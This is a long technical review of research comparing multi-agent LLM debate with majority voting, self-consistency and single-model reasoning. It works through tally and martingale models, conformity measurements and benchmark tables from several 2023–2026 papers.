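*M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a comparison covering both text and images, did find that standard debate improved on direct and step-by-step prompting for most datasets and models. Debates with an opposing side often did worse than a single agent, which the paper attributes to conflicting arguments that disrupt the reasoning. The gain for standard debate is evidence that a panel can beat one copy, but it doesn't show whether the exchange was responsible, because a vote would also beat one copy on most of these kinds of question.

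Researchers who want to improve debate now tend to start from its weak record against the vote. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues say that plain debate often does worse than a majority vote despite using more computation, and they propose changes to the procedure. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* looks for the cause in the agents' incentives to compete or seek consensus.

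### An early warning about settings

In November 2023, six months after Du and colleagues circulated their paper, Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues raised doubts about debate in *Should we be going MAD?* They compared three debate systems with several methods that don't use debate, running GPT-3.5 on seven datasets, three of them medical. They tried many settings for each system, such as different prompts and numbers of agents or rounds.

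With the best settings for each dataset, the debate procedure from Du and colleagues did about as well as self-consistency, averaging about 52 percent over the seven datasets against 52 to 53 percent. By median score it did worse, averaging about 48 percent against 50 to 51. (The ranges allow for an apparent error in the published table, where self-consistency's best score on one dataset is below its median.) A user who doesn't know the best settings in advance should expect a score closer to the median.

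On MedQA, debate's best score was 64 percent, compared with 60 percent for self-consistency. But Medprompt, which varies how it presents the question and combines several independent answers, scored 65 percent and cost less.

Smit and colleagues also tested whether good settings carry over to new questions. They chose each system's settings on two datasets and scored it on a third dataset of the same kind, medical or non-medical. All but one system beat the single agent on the medical datasets, while the single agent beat all but two on the non-medical ones. Only self-consistency beat the single agent in both groups.

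Multi-Persona, Liang and colleagues' design with opposing agents called the "angel" and the "devil", was the worst of the paper's debate systems on medical questions. Its final answers were on average less accurate than the angel's first answers, so the debate spoiled more answers than it corrected. This follows from the design, since the devil has to object even when the angel is right.

Smit and colleagues added a line to the prompt telling an agent to agree with the others a given percentage of the time, and varied the percentage. On 376 medical exam questions, the right percentage improved Multi-Persona by about 15 percent and Du and colleagues' procedure by about 5 percent, but barely affected the third system, ChatEval. With agreement set to 90 percent, Multi-Persona went from the worst method on MedQA to the best, ahead of Medprompt and self-consistency.

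This is the paper's strongest result for debate. Oddly, the debate worked best when the agent assigned to disagree was told to agree nine times out of ten. Much of the improvement probably came from removing unhelpful objections, which a plain vote never introduces. That can't explain all of it, because the tuned debate also beat self-consistency, which is a plain vote. But the researchers chose the 90 percent setting using what they describe as a subset of MedQA, so the final test was not entirely new to them.

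The best level of agreement also depended on the questions. More disagreement helped on CIAR, a set of fifty arithmetic puzzles with tempting wrong answers. That makes sense, because a devil's advocate is useful when the obvious answer is usually wrong, but someone has to know that beforehand to choose the right level. The level that worked for GPT-3.5 also worked for GPT-4, but not for Mixtral 8x7B, an open model.

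### Debate against one long chain of thought

With newer reasoning models, the tokens a debate would use could go either to a vote or to longer thinking by a single copy. These models write out a long passage of thinking before they answer, and a user can often set how long it may be.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared these two uses on questions that require linking several facts. It tested Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, all from 2025. Every system had the same total budget of thinking tokens, which excludes prompts and final answers. In the debate version, two agents answered, each criticized the other's answer, and an aggregator produced the final answer. The single agent could use the entire budget in one pass.

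With a budget of 100 thinking tokens, debate averaged 37.0 percent and the single agent averaged 29.0 percent. Tran and Kiela set this result aside because 100 tokens are too few for any useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, the single agent led 39.0 to 38.0. At every budget above the lowest, the single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

The average at 500 tokens doesn't show how much the models differed. The single agent scored higher than debate on both datasets with Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini Flash, but debate scored higher on both with Gemini Pro (66.0 to 60.0 and 43.5 to 39.1). Debate may have a real advantage with the most capable model in the test, but the difference could also come from unequal budgets. Tran and Kiela found that a single call to a Gemini model showed much less thinking than the requested limit allowed, while several calls together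 showed more. If the hidden thinking followed the same pattern, the debating agents thought for longer than the single agent.

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical argument for the single agent. Let *C* be everything it has in its context, *M* the messages that agents would write from that context, and *Y* the right answer. Since the messages derive from the context, they can't contain more information about the answer than the context does:

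$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

An ideal reader of the full context therefore does at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. But real models overlook facts in long or cluttered contexts, and Tran and Kiela accept that messages which filter out the clutter could then help. The inequality explains why splitting up the work brings no automatic benefit, but experiments are needed to find out whether a particular model loses more by overlooking facts or by summarizing them.

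This comparison doesn't settle whether debate works better than a plain vote. Tran and Kiela included a system in which several agents answered independently, but a judge chose among the answers instead of counting them. On the models they tested, one long pass is a stronger baseline than one short answer, so a debate now has to outperform the long pass as well as the vote.

There seems to be no published matched-budget comparison of debate and voting on a model released in 2026. The comparisons above mostly involve models whose mistakes a vote can often correct. If stronger models mostly make mistakes that every copy repeats, debate could add more to a vote, provided that copies with the same misconception can correct it through debate.

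## Why exchanging answers need not raise expected accuracy

Choi and colleagues also proposed a mathematical explanation for debate's poor results compared with a plain vote. In their model, reading the other copies' answers can change a copy's answer but does not change its expected accuracy.

### Belief as a tally

Each agent in the model keeps a tally of support for every possible answer. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and an agent's tally is (3, 2), meaning three units of support for the right answer and two for the wrong one. The agent then gives the right answer with probability 3/5, which Choi and colleagues call its belief in that answer. A tally of (30, 20) gives the same belief, but shifting it by the same amount takes ten times as much new support.

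Formally, the tally sets the shape of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities. To answer, the agent first draws a set of probabilities from this distribution, say 0.7 and 0.3, and then uses them to draw an answer. If $\alpha_k$ is the support for answer *k*, the overall chance of giving that answer is its share of the tally:

$$\Pr(y=k)=\frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

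The agent then reads all the panel's answers, including its own, and adds one unit of support for each answer. These are the possible results of one exchange when five agents with tallies of (3, 2) answer independently.

| Right answers out of five | Probability | New tally | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | (3, 7) | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7% | (4, 6) | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0% | (5, 5) | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6% | (6, 4) | 0.6 |
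| 4 | 25.9% | (7, 3) | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8% | (8, 2) | 0.8 |

The belief changes about two thirds of the time. Weighted by their probabilities, though, the new beliefs average exactly 0.6.

### The proof

A martingale is a random sequence whose expected next value equals its current value, whatever has happened so far. A gambler's money over a series of fair bets is the usual example.

To see that an agent's belief is a martingale, call the belief *p* and the total of the tally *S*, so that the right answer has *pS* units of support. The agent reads *n* answers, each right with probability *p*, and so expects *np* of them to be right. The new total is always *S* + *n*. The expected new belief is therefore

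$$\frac{pS+np}{S+n}=\frac{p\,(S+n)}{S+n}=p$$

All the agents started with the same tally and read the same answers, so their tallies are still identical afterwards, and the same argument applies to every later round. The expected belief in the wrong answer also stays the same, because the algebra doesn't depend on which answer is right.

The proof doesn't require correlated errors. In the example, the five first answers are independent, and the expected belief still doesn't change. *Breaking the Martingale Curse* (2026), which proposes a debate rule to avoid this result, attributes it to correlated errors, though.

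### What happens to the final vote

The theorem is about the average agent's accuracy, but the accuracy of a panel's majority vote also depends on how often the agents are wrong on the same questions. If five agents are each right 80 percent of the time, the majority is right 94 percent of the time when they answer independently, but only 80 percent of the time when they always agree.

An exchange moves a panel from the first case towards the second. In the example with tallies of (3, 2), a vote on the first answers is right 68.3 percent of the time. After one exchange, all five agents share a tally that depends on how many of the first answers happened to be right, and a vote on their second answers is right 66.7 percent of the time. With more rounds, the vote's accuracy falls towards about 65 percent, while the average agent's stays at 60 percent. Choi and colleagues conclude that voting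 accounts for essentially all of the gain from debate. In this example, voting on the first answers produces the whole gain, and the exchange then removes part of it.

Correlation between the copies' answers makes a majority vote more accurate when the model favours a wrong answer. If five independent copies are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only 32 percent of the time, but if they always agree, it is right 40 percent of the time. Correlation brings the vote's accuracy closer to that of a single copy, which lowers it on questions the model tends to get right and raises it on the others.

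Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured how correlated real copies become. They ran panels of three copies of Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B for twelve rounds. In a control condition, the copies revised just as often but saw only their own earlier answers. On questions where the first answers had differed, three debating copies were equivalent by the end to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters under Kish's formula, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control. By then, 94 to 99 percent of the debating panels were unanimous, compared with about 36 percent of the control panels.

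The tally model doesn't predict convergence this strong. In the (3, 2) example, the correlation between two agents' answers is 0.05 after one exchange and levels off at about 0.12. The shared belief settles somewhere between 0 and 1, so the agents would keep disagreeing indefinitely.

### The model against the measurements

To test the theorem, Choi and colleagues plotted the average accuracy of five copies over five rounds of debate and found that it stayed essentially flat. But the plot starts after the first exchange. The single-copy scores from their main experiment give an estimate of accuracy before that exchange. The table combines both sets of figures for Qwen2.5-7B on the two maths benchmarks, as percentages of correct answers.

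| Exchanges | Arithmetic: average copy | Arithmetic: vote | GSM8K: average copy | GSM8K: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.4 | 99.0 | 87.1 | 94.0 |
| 1 | 54.0 | not reported | 77.4 | not reported |
| 2 | 48.8 | 76.0 | 72.7 | 88.7 |
| 3 | 48.8 | 67.0 | 72.4 | 85.3 |
| 5 | 49.4 | 67.0 | 72.9 | 83.3 |

The average copy's accuracy on arithmetic fell 27 points in the first exchange, far more than chance would explain if exchanging answers left accuracy unchanged on average. Replies that ran out of space before stating an answer could account for some of the loss. The tally model cannot represent the cause, whatever it is.

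After the second exchange, the model fits much better. The average copy's accuracy barely changed, but the vote's accuracy fell nine points on arithmetic and five on GSM8K. This pattern would occur if the copies increasingly made the same mistakes.

Results on the other benchmarks are mixed. Qwen's averages on professional medicine and HellaSwag stayed within two points of its single-copy scores throughout, but its average on formal logic fell from 49 to 40 percent over five exchanges. Llama-3.1-8B's average on CommonsenseQA rose from 68 to 73 percent over two exchanges.

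Choi and colleagues also ran a more direct test on formal logic, using the sparse form of debate. They took the panel's answers at one point in a debate, ran the next round five times from there, and compared the average accuracy before and after. Across six comparisons, the change ranged from −0.5 to +2.3 points. This is good evidence that a round of debate has little effect on average accuracy across the benchmark as a whole, but gains on some questions could still be cancelling losses on others.

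Batra and colleagues' results suggest that some cancelling does happen. Suppose three copies are split two to one, and each keeps adopting an answer picked at random from the three until all agree. The majority's expected share of the answers stays at two thirds, and its final share must be all or nothing, so its answer should win two thirds of the time. Among real panels that started with this split and became unanimous, the majority's answer won 73 to 83 percent of the time, depending on the model, which is somewhat more often than random copying would produce.

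Favouring the majority answer can raise the copies' average accuracy without making debate better than a vote. If five independent copies that are each right 80 percent of the time all switch to the majority's answer, their average accuracy rises to 94 percent, but a plain vote on their first answers would have scored the same. Choi and colleagues proposed changes to debate that make copies keep or adopt the majority answer. With these changes, Qwen's debate average reached at most 76.3 percent, just short of the vote's 76.9 percent.

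### When right answers carry more weight

The tally model assumes that agents count answers and ignore the reasons for them, but real copies clearly respond to reasoning too. Batra and colleagues showed copies of Qwen3.5-9B either only the final answers of peers who disagreed with them or only the peers' reasoning. The answers alone multiplied the odds of the peer's answer over the copy's own by about 1.8, and the reasoning multiplied them by about 3.7. The two effects are hard to separate completely, because a worked solution usually reveals its answer even without the last line.

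But the theorem can still hold when agents respond to reasons. If bad arguments persuade them as well as good ones, the expected belief doesn't change. Expected accuracy doesn't rise either if every agent gives its own answers extra weight, since this makes all beliefs harder to change without favouring the right answer. Batra and colleagues found a strong effect of this kind. Labelling the same text as the copy's own earlier reply instead of a peer's multiplied the odds that the copy would give that text's answer by 2.1 to 3.7, depending on the model.

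The theorem fails when right and wrong answers carry different weights. Suppose a right answer adds two units to the tally and a wrong one adds one, perhaps because the argument for the right answer holds up better when another copy checks it. In the (3, 2) example, one exchange then raises the expected belief from 0.60 to 0.68. If wrong answers count double instead, the expected belief falls to 0.51.

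Debate's worst result for Qwen2.5-7B was on arithmetic, even though right answers would plausibly have this advantage mainly in maths. Another copy can find the faulty step in a wrong maths solution, while a misremembered fact has no comparable step to check. Either the copies weren't checking the steps well, or problems with the format hid the benefit.

In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) work out how good the checking has to be. They add a second kind of support to the tally, for evidence that an answer is correct, and use the tally only for accounting, not to describe how a model thinks. The added evidence raises belief in the right answer only if the share supporting that answer is larger than the current belief. If that belief is 0.6, checks that favour the right answer 55 percent of the time lower it, even though they are right more often than not.

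Overturning a wrong majority takes stronger evidence. If the right answer has two units of support and the wrong one has five, the evidence must favour the right answer by more than three units. When Zhao and colleagues tracked debates round by round, Qwen2.5-3B made no progress, as the neutral model predicts, while the newer Qwen3-4B improved on the vote. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) contains a similar theorem, in which an agent's private critique of the replies supplies the extra evidence.

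Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, modelled debate differently and proved that it can outperform a majority vote. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents their theorem alongside Choi and colleagues' and restates one of its steps, that expected accuracy in the next round is higher if the current replies include one that strongly fits the truth than if none does. This also holds in the tally model, where one right answer out of five leaves a belief of 0.4 and none leaves 0.3. Both values are below the starting belief of 0.6, so the two theorems are compatible on this step, and their disagreement must be about how strongly a right reply influences the others.

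### Agents that differ or see only some replies

Copies with identical prompts plausibly start with equal beliefs, but agents with different prompts or from different models may not. Suppose one agent has a tally of (4, 1) and another has (2, 3), so their beliefs in the correct answer are 0.8 and 0.4. If each reads both answers, the first agent's expected belief falls to 0.74 and the second's rises to 0.46. These changes are equal in size, so the average stays at 0.6.

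Choi and colleagues prove a general version of this. When every agent reads every reply and all the tallies have the same total, the panel's pooled belief is a martingale even though the individual beliefs aren't. Exchanging answers therefore doesn't automatically benefit a mixture of strong and weak agents.

The condition about equal totals matters because a larger tally is harder to shift. If the better agent in the example has (8, 2) instead of (4, 1), the average belief rises from 0.60 to 0.61. If the worse agent has the larger tally, (4, 6) instead of (2, 3), the average falls to 0.59. Larger tallies help when they belong to the agents who know more. Zhu and colleagues use the same idea when they weight answers by confidence, and they prove that expected belief in the right answer rises if confidence correlates with correctness. That condition is hard to meet for copies like those of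 GPT-3.5, which reported high confidence on both sides of a disagreement.

The theorem can also fail when agents read only some of the replies. Choi and colleagues give an example with three agents in a line, where the middle one reads everyone and the two at the ends read only the middle one and themselves. All three start with (1, 1), and only the first agent answers correctly. Their beliefs become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25. The middle agent's belief is higher than the average of about 0.38, so its expected value falls in the next round.

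In a ring, where each agent reads itself and its two neighbours, individual beliefs also stop being martingales. But the panel's average belief remains a martingale because every agent has the same number of readers and a tally of the same size. This may be why sparse debate looked neutral in the formal logic test.

### How similar models amplify a shared mistake

In *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu modelled a panel that strengthens whatever most of its members already favour. They assume that a hidden concept, such as a fact or a method, lies behind every question and reply. An agent infers the likely concept from the question and the replies it has read, then writes its new reply from that concept. If *x* is the question, $z_1$ to $z_n$ are the earlier replies and θ is a concept, the probability of a new reply *z* is proportional to

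$$\sum_{\theta} P(z\mid\theta)\,P(x\mid\theta)\,P(\theta)\prod_{j=1}^{n}P(z_j\mid\theta)$$

The part before the product represents what the agent would do alone, and the product represents the influence of the replies. Because the replies' effects multiply, a majority gains weight much faster than in the tally model.

In a made-up example, one concept leads to the right answer and the other is a misconception. Before reading any replies, an agent gives the right concept a probability of 0.6. Each reply is twice as likely under the concept it matches as under the other. After the agent reads four right replies and one wrong one, its belief in the right concept is 0.92, where the tally would give 0.7. After one right reply and four wrong ones, its belief is 0.16, where the tally would give 0.4.

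If the five replies are independent and each is right with probability 0.6, one exchange raises the average belief in the right concept from 0.60 to 0.69, which is about the accuracy of a plain vote among the five. If the misconception is more likely, that average falls from 0.40 to 0.31. On this account, debate behaves much like a vote, even on questions where the vote picks the wrong answer.

Estornell and Liu prove that as a panel of identical copies grows, the chance that the leading concept changes from one round to the next falls to zero. They also show that when many replies point to the same concept, they outweigh the question, which appears in the formula only once. The more agents share a misconception, the lower the panel's expected accuracy at the end of the debate. In one of their examples, several models knew that the song "Take Me Home, Country Roads" is about West Virginia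 but treated West Virginia and Virginia as the same place, so they all answered the question wrongly.

These results depend on strong assumptions. One is that once an agent has settled on a concept, its reply no longer depends on the question or on what the others wrote, so it can't correct one line of a peer's calculation. Another is that every reply counts as separate evidence, even when copies repeat one misconception, so the formula describes agents that give repetition too much weight. The published proof that the leading concept stops changing also has a gap. It shows that the copies agree within a round, but they keep the same concept in the next round only if replies written from a concept are also evidence for that concept.

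Estornell and Liu showed models eleven replies and varied how many of them gave a chosen answer. GPT-3.5 and small Llama and Mistral models became more likely to repeat the answer as more replies contained it. The tally model also predicts this rise, so the result doesn't establish amplification. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) comes closer to showing it. In its tests, debates converged on a shared bias, such as a preference for technology companies in investment advice, especially at low sampling temperatures.

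### Three ways to weaken the majority's pull

Estornell and Liu propose changing the replies before the agents read them. Their procedure pools the replies from all rounds so far and applies three interventions in order.

1. Quality pruning keeps the half of the replies whose embeddings are closest to the question's.
2. Diversity pruning picks from these the replies that differ most from one another, as many as there are agents.
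3. Misconception refutation has a model list the errors in each remaining reply and then correct them with as few changes as possible.

In tests with panels of six copies over ten rounds, the combination raised GPT-3.5's debate accuracy from 74 to 79 percent on MMLU, from 63 to 69 percent on TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and from 88 to 93 percent on arithmetic. It raised Llama-3 8B's debate accuracy on arithmetic from 33 to 48 percent.

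The three interventions contributed very unequally. Refutation, the only one that checks whether a reply is correct, accounts for nearly all of the gain on arithmetic, where it alone scored 92 percent with GPT-3.5 and 49 percent with Llama-3. Diversity pruning alone often lowered accuracy. On MMLU, Mistral 7B fell from 65 percent with ordinary debate to 58 percent with pruning, and Llama-2 7B fell from 47 to 40. This fits the tally model, because giving a minority more influence helps only when the minority tends to be right.

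Estornell and Liu didn't compare their method with a plain vote. Refutation needs additional model calls for every reply, so a vote using the same number of calls might have gained as much.

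## How agents converge when questions have a right answer

Researchers first proposed debate partly to help models that can't get past their first idea. Liang, He and colleagues (2023) named this problem degeneration of thought in *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate*. They argued that once a model is confident in an answer, it produces no new ideas by reflecting on its own, even if the answer is wrong.

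One example is a puzzle about how many times a circle turns when it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The model compared the circumferences and answered three. When asked to reflect, it confirmed its formula and kept that answer. In a debate, a second copy objected that travelling around the large circle adds one more turn, which gives the right answer of four.

Liang and colleagues suggested three causes: biases learned in training, resistance to changing an answer, and a lack of outside feedback. A second copy of the model can supply feedback, but it has the same biases.

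Debate did help on questions chosen to provoke the problem. On 200 CIAR puzzles, GPT-3.5 scored 27.5 percent with self-reflection, 29.5 with a plain vote and 37.0 with debate. In a test on ambiguous Chinese sentences, the two debaters' English translations scored 49.7 for variety of wording, while a single copy's first and revised translations scored 19.3. But one debater was prompted to disagree with the other, so we would expect their wording to differ. CIAR's trick questions also favor a method that raises objections. When Liang and colleagues forced debates to continue instead of letting a judge end them, the translations got worse.

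Copies of a model can abandon a wrong first answer when one of them is told to argue against it, but in a cooperative debate no copy is given that role. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Mental Set to Improve Reasoning through Diverse Multi-Agent Debate*, argue that debating agents often reason in the same way even when they have different personas. They call this a "fixed mental set".

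### Ten copies and two controls

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether cooperating copies do better than copies working alone. They ran panels of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B or Ministral-3-8B for three rounds, and the copies answered independently in the first. In the later rounds of the debates, each copy saw its own last answer and the other nine copies' answers, confidence ratings and shortened reasoning.

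In one control, each copy received the same revision prompt but saw only its own previous answer. In the other, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether extra text changes the result regardless of its content. All three conditions used thirty model calls and ended in a vote among ten copies.

The questions came from GSM-Hard, which replaces the numbers in school maths problems with large, unusual ones, and from five difficult MMLU subjects, including college physics and formal logic. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

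| Benchmark and model | One copy | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6 | 58.8 | 61.0 | 63.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7 | 39.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 65.0 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0 | 45.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 |

Debate scored lower than revising alone in every row. On GSM-Hard, reading other copies' solutions to the same problem helped Qwen less than reading solutions to different problems. Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that the unrelated solutions were still coherent reasoning, so Qwen may have picked up useful calculation steps or formatting from them.

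Some rows are more reliable than others. Qwen's GSM-Hard result covers 1,017 problems, but every other row covers only 100 questions, each run three times. For Llama, neither difference between debate and revising alone is statistically significant.

Some of the published significance levels also don't match the published counts. On GSM-Hard, there were 20 cases out of 300 where Llama's panel was right only when revising alone, and 15 where it was right only when debating. The test named in the paper gives a p-value of about 0.5 for those counts, not the reported 0.155. For Ministral on MMLU-Hard, the paper reports a p-value of 0.002, but a difference of ten answers in 300 can't give one below 0.004 on that test. The strongest evidence against debate is therefore the result from Qwen's large sample and Ministral's 28-point deficit, both on GSM-Hard.

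Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as revising alone. Qwen used 18,240 tokens per problem on GSM-Hard when debating and 5,396 when revising alone. The copies wrote about the same amount in both conditions, so almost all the extra tokens came from reading one another's replies. Ministral's debates on MMLU-Hard used the most tokens, 28,631 per question. A single Qwen copy with more room to reason and an instruction to check its work used 619 tokens and scored 66.7 percent on MMLU-Hard, the same as ten copies revising alone.

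### The vote before and after the exchange

Ministral's debates on GSM-Hard did worse than a plain vote on the agents' first answers. The vote scored 27.7 percent in round one, 18.3 percent in round two and 20.7 percent in round three.

Qwen's debates did much better than a plain vote. In round one, at least one of its ten copies had the right answer on only 39.7 percent of GSM-Hard problems, so a vote could not have scored higher than that. After debate, the vote scored 58.8 percent. Qwen's copies gained even more by revising alone, so a study without that control would have credited debate with a gain of at least 19 points.

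Both conditions probably gained so much because the first prompt limited the reasoning to four lines and the revision prompt dropped the limit. If so, the second attempt would have helped with or without other copies.

Qwen's results also show that a model revising alone can find right answers it didn't give at first. When the copies worked alone, the share of problems that at least one copy got right rose from 39.7 to 70.3 percent, and many of those right answers were ones no copy had given in the first round. In debate, the share reached 66.3 percent in round two and then fell to 64.5. Ministral's share rose from 57.0 to 67.0 percent when the copies worked alone and fell to 53.0 percent in debate.

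Debate did beat solo revision in one smaller test, which used the reasoning model Qwen3-8B. On 100 MMLU-Hard questions, the accuracy of the copies' vote rose from 86 to 90 percent with debate and to 87 percent when copies revised alone. On GSM-Hard, it fell from 73 to 72 percent with debate and barely changed without it.

### How much the copies conformed

Bertalanič and Fortuna measured how often a copy's final answer matched the most common answer from the previous round. The rate ranged from 26.5 percent for Ministral on GSM-Hard to 85.5 percent for Qwen on MMLU-Hard. They describe this as sycophantic adoption of the majority's answer, but the measure appears to include copies that already held that answer. On questions with four options, copies that read unrelated text matched the most common letter in that text about 25 percent of the time, the rate expected by chance. A panel of Qwen2.5-32B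 copies had a rate of 95.4 percent even though its voted answers had stopped changing.

Comparing debate with copies revising alone better measures how debate affects agreement. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 87.2 percent of Qwen's copies gave the panel's most common answer in round one. That share fell to 81.7 percent when copies revised alone and rose to 90.1 percent when they debated. Across both benchmarks, agreement among Qwen's and Llama's copies was 8 to 21 percentage points higher after debate than after revising alone, but debate did not make the panel's vote more accurate.

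Ministral failed differently on GSM-Hard. Between the second and third rounds, its copies changed 70 percent of their right answers, but they rarely settled on the majority's answer, and they agreed less than copies working alone. Adding unrelated text to the prompt also lowered its score by 17 points compared with revising alone, so much of the drop came from having other text in the prompt, whatever it was about.

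Cut-off replies distorted an earlier version of the MMLU-Hard test. With replies limited to 350 tokens, 82 percent of Ministral's replies in the last round of debate were cut off before stating an answer, and the panel scored 40.7 percent. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 62.0 percent. On GSM-Hard, fewer than 1 percent of replies were unreadable, so cut-off replies don't explain Ministral's collapse there.

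The paper also reports oracle gaps of up to 32.3 points. The largest was for Ministral on GSM-Hard, where at least one copy was right on 53.0 percent of problems but the vote was right on only 20.7 percent. But a large gap doesn't by itself show that debate suppressed right answers. On MMLU-Hard, copies revising alone had larger gaps than debating copies for all three models, because ten scattered answers to a four-option question will usually include the right one.

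Results on individual problems give stronger evidence. In 100 of Ministral's 300 GSM-Hard cases, the panel was right after the copies revised alone but wrong after they debated. In 56 of those 100 cases, a majority of the copies had been right before the debate started.

### How average accuracy changes in a round

Two rates determine whether a round of debate makes the average copy more accurate. The vulnerability rate *V* is the chance that a copy with a right answer abandons it, and the recovery rate *R* is the chance that a copy with a wrong answer corrects it. If a share *p* of the copies is right before the round, the share that is right afterwards is expected to be $p(1-V)+(1-p)R$. Subtracting *p* gives the change in accuracy:

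$$\Delta p=(1-p)R-pV$$

Accuracy rises if *p* is below $R/(R+V)$ and falls if it is above. A recovery rate higher than the vulnerability rate therefore doesn't guarantee that accuracy will rise, because when most copies are already right, there are more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct.

Bertalanič and Fortuna published both rates for the step from round two to round three, along with the average copy's accuracy in round three. These figures let us estimate its accuracy in round two. The figures below are percentages, except the change, which is in percentage points.

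| Panel | Vulnerability | Recovery | Break-even accuracy | Round two (estimated) | Round three | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 6.9 | 18.8 | 73.2 | 50.2 | 56.1 | +5.9 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 70.0 | 10.7 | 13.3 | 19.2 | 14.4 | −4.8 |
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 12.9 | 18.9 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 59.9 | −0.2 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 14.8 | 17.7 | 54.5 | 61.2 | 59.0 | −2.2 |

Qwen's copies improved on GSM-Hard because they started well below the break-even accuracy. Ministral's copies got worse because they lost most of the few right answers they had. Given the margins of error, that drop could be anywhere from about zero to nine points.

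On MMLU-Hard, both models corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones. According to the formula, though, Qwen's average stayed flat in that round, and Ministral's fell slightly if it changed at all. This contradicts Bertalanič and Fortuna's explanation that the vote cancelled out individual gains.

### Better copies, worse panel

On GSM-Hard, individual copies were more accurate after debate than after revising alone, but their vote was less accurate. The average Qwen copy was right 56.1 percent of the time after debate and 54.0 percent after revising alone, while the vote was right 58.8 and 61.0 percent of the time. For Llama, the average copy scored 36.9 percent after debate and 32.2 percent after revising alone, while the vote scored 39.3 and 41.0 percent.

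Debate can make the average copy more accurate while making the majority vote less accurate. Suppose ten copies answer two questions, and six are right on each when they work alone. The average copy is then right 60 percent of the time, and the vote is right on both questions. Suppose that after a debate all ten are right on the first question, but only three are right on the second and the other seven share a wrong answer. The average rises to 65 percent, but the vote is now wrong on the second question.

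The four extra right answers on the first question don't change the panel's result, because the vote was already correct, but losing three right answers on the second question makes its result wrong. When copies work alone, their errors are more spread out over different wrong answers, so the right answer can still get the most votes.

### Fewer peers and more varied first answers

Debating copies might conform less if they saw fewer replies. When Qwen's copies each read replies from two randomly chosen peers instead of nine, agreement fell from 83.5 to 78.4 percent on GSM-Hard and from 90.1 to 81.6 percent on MMLU-Hard. Accuracy hardly changed, going from 58.8 to 59.7 percent on GSM-Hard and staying at 60.7 percent on MMLU-Hard. Reading two replies used less than half as many tokens as reading nine.

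Raising the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7 made Qwen's first answers more varied, but debate removed most of the difference. On GSM-Hard, first-round agreement fell from 58.4 to 49.5 percent, while agreement after debate fell only from 83.5 to 82.5 percent. At the higher temperature, debate's accuracy was half a point higher on GSM-Hard and one point higher on MMLU-Hard.

The score for revising alone on MMLU-Hard fell from 66.7 to 60.0 percent at the higher temperature, slightly below debate's 61.7. That 1.7-point gap isn't significant, but Qwen's six-point advantage from revising alone at the lower temperature may not be reliable either.

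Using a larger model did not reduce conformity. In a preliminary test on 100 GSM-Hard problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 58.6 percent with debate and 63.0 percent when its copies revised their answers alone. Agreement after debate reached 96.5 percent, and no panel changed its voted answer between the second and third rounds.

### Conformity and warranted updating

A copy that disagrees with nine others has often made a slip, so it may have good reason to switch to the majority's answer. But the nine may share a mistake, which the copy can detect only by checking the reasoning.

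Stated confidence wouldn't help much in telling right answers from wrong ones. In the first round on GSM-Hard, the Qwen copies that answered correctly reported an average confidence of 99.1 out of 100, and those that answered incorrectly reported 97.6.

If copies switch to the majority's answer more often when it is right than when it is wrong, that is one sign that their updating is warranted. *Group Perspective Matters* (2026) reports both rates for ordinary debate with Qwen3-8B.

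| Benchmark | Right minority yields to wrong majority | Wrong minority adopts right majority |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 43.3% | 65.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 51.4% | 73.9% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 22.5% | 74.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 41.7% | 79.3% |

The copies seem to respond to something besides how many of them give an answer, since on all four benchmarks they follow a majority more often when it is right than when it is wrong. But they give up right answers most often on maths, where the steps should be easiest to check.

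An agent that resists a majority may not have checked its answer carefully. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), a study of logical reasoning, agents in a minority were better at keeping a right answer than at correcting a wrong one. The paper attributes this to a bias towards their first position. Agents that started in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97 percent of the time.

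Agents sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to other agents, so *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) includes a self-reflection control. It also compares how GPT-4o responds to bare positions, assertions, generic text, and plausible but wrong reasoning. If generic text changed as many answers as wrong reasoning did, persuasion would be a poor explanation for the changes.

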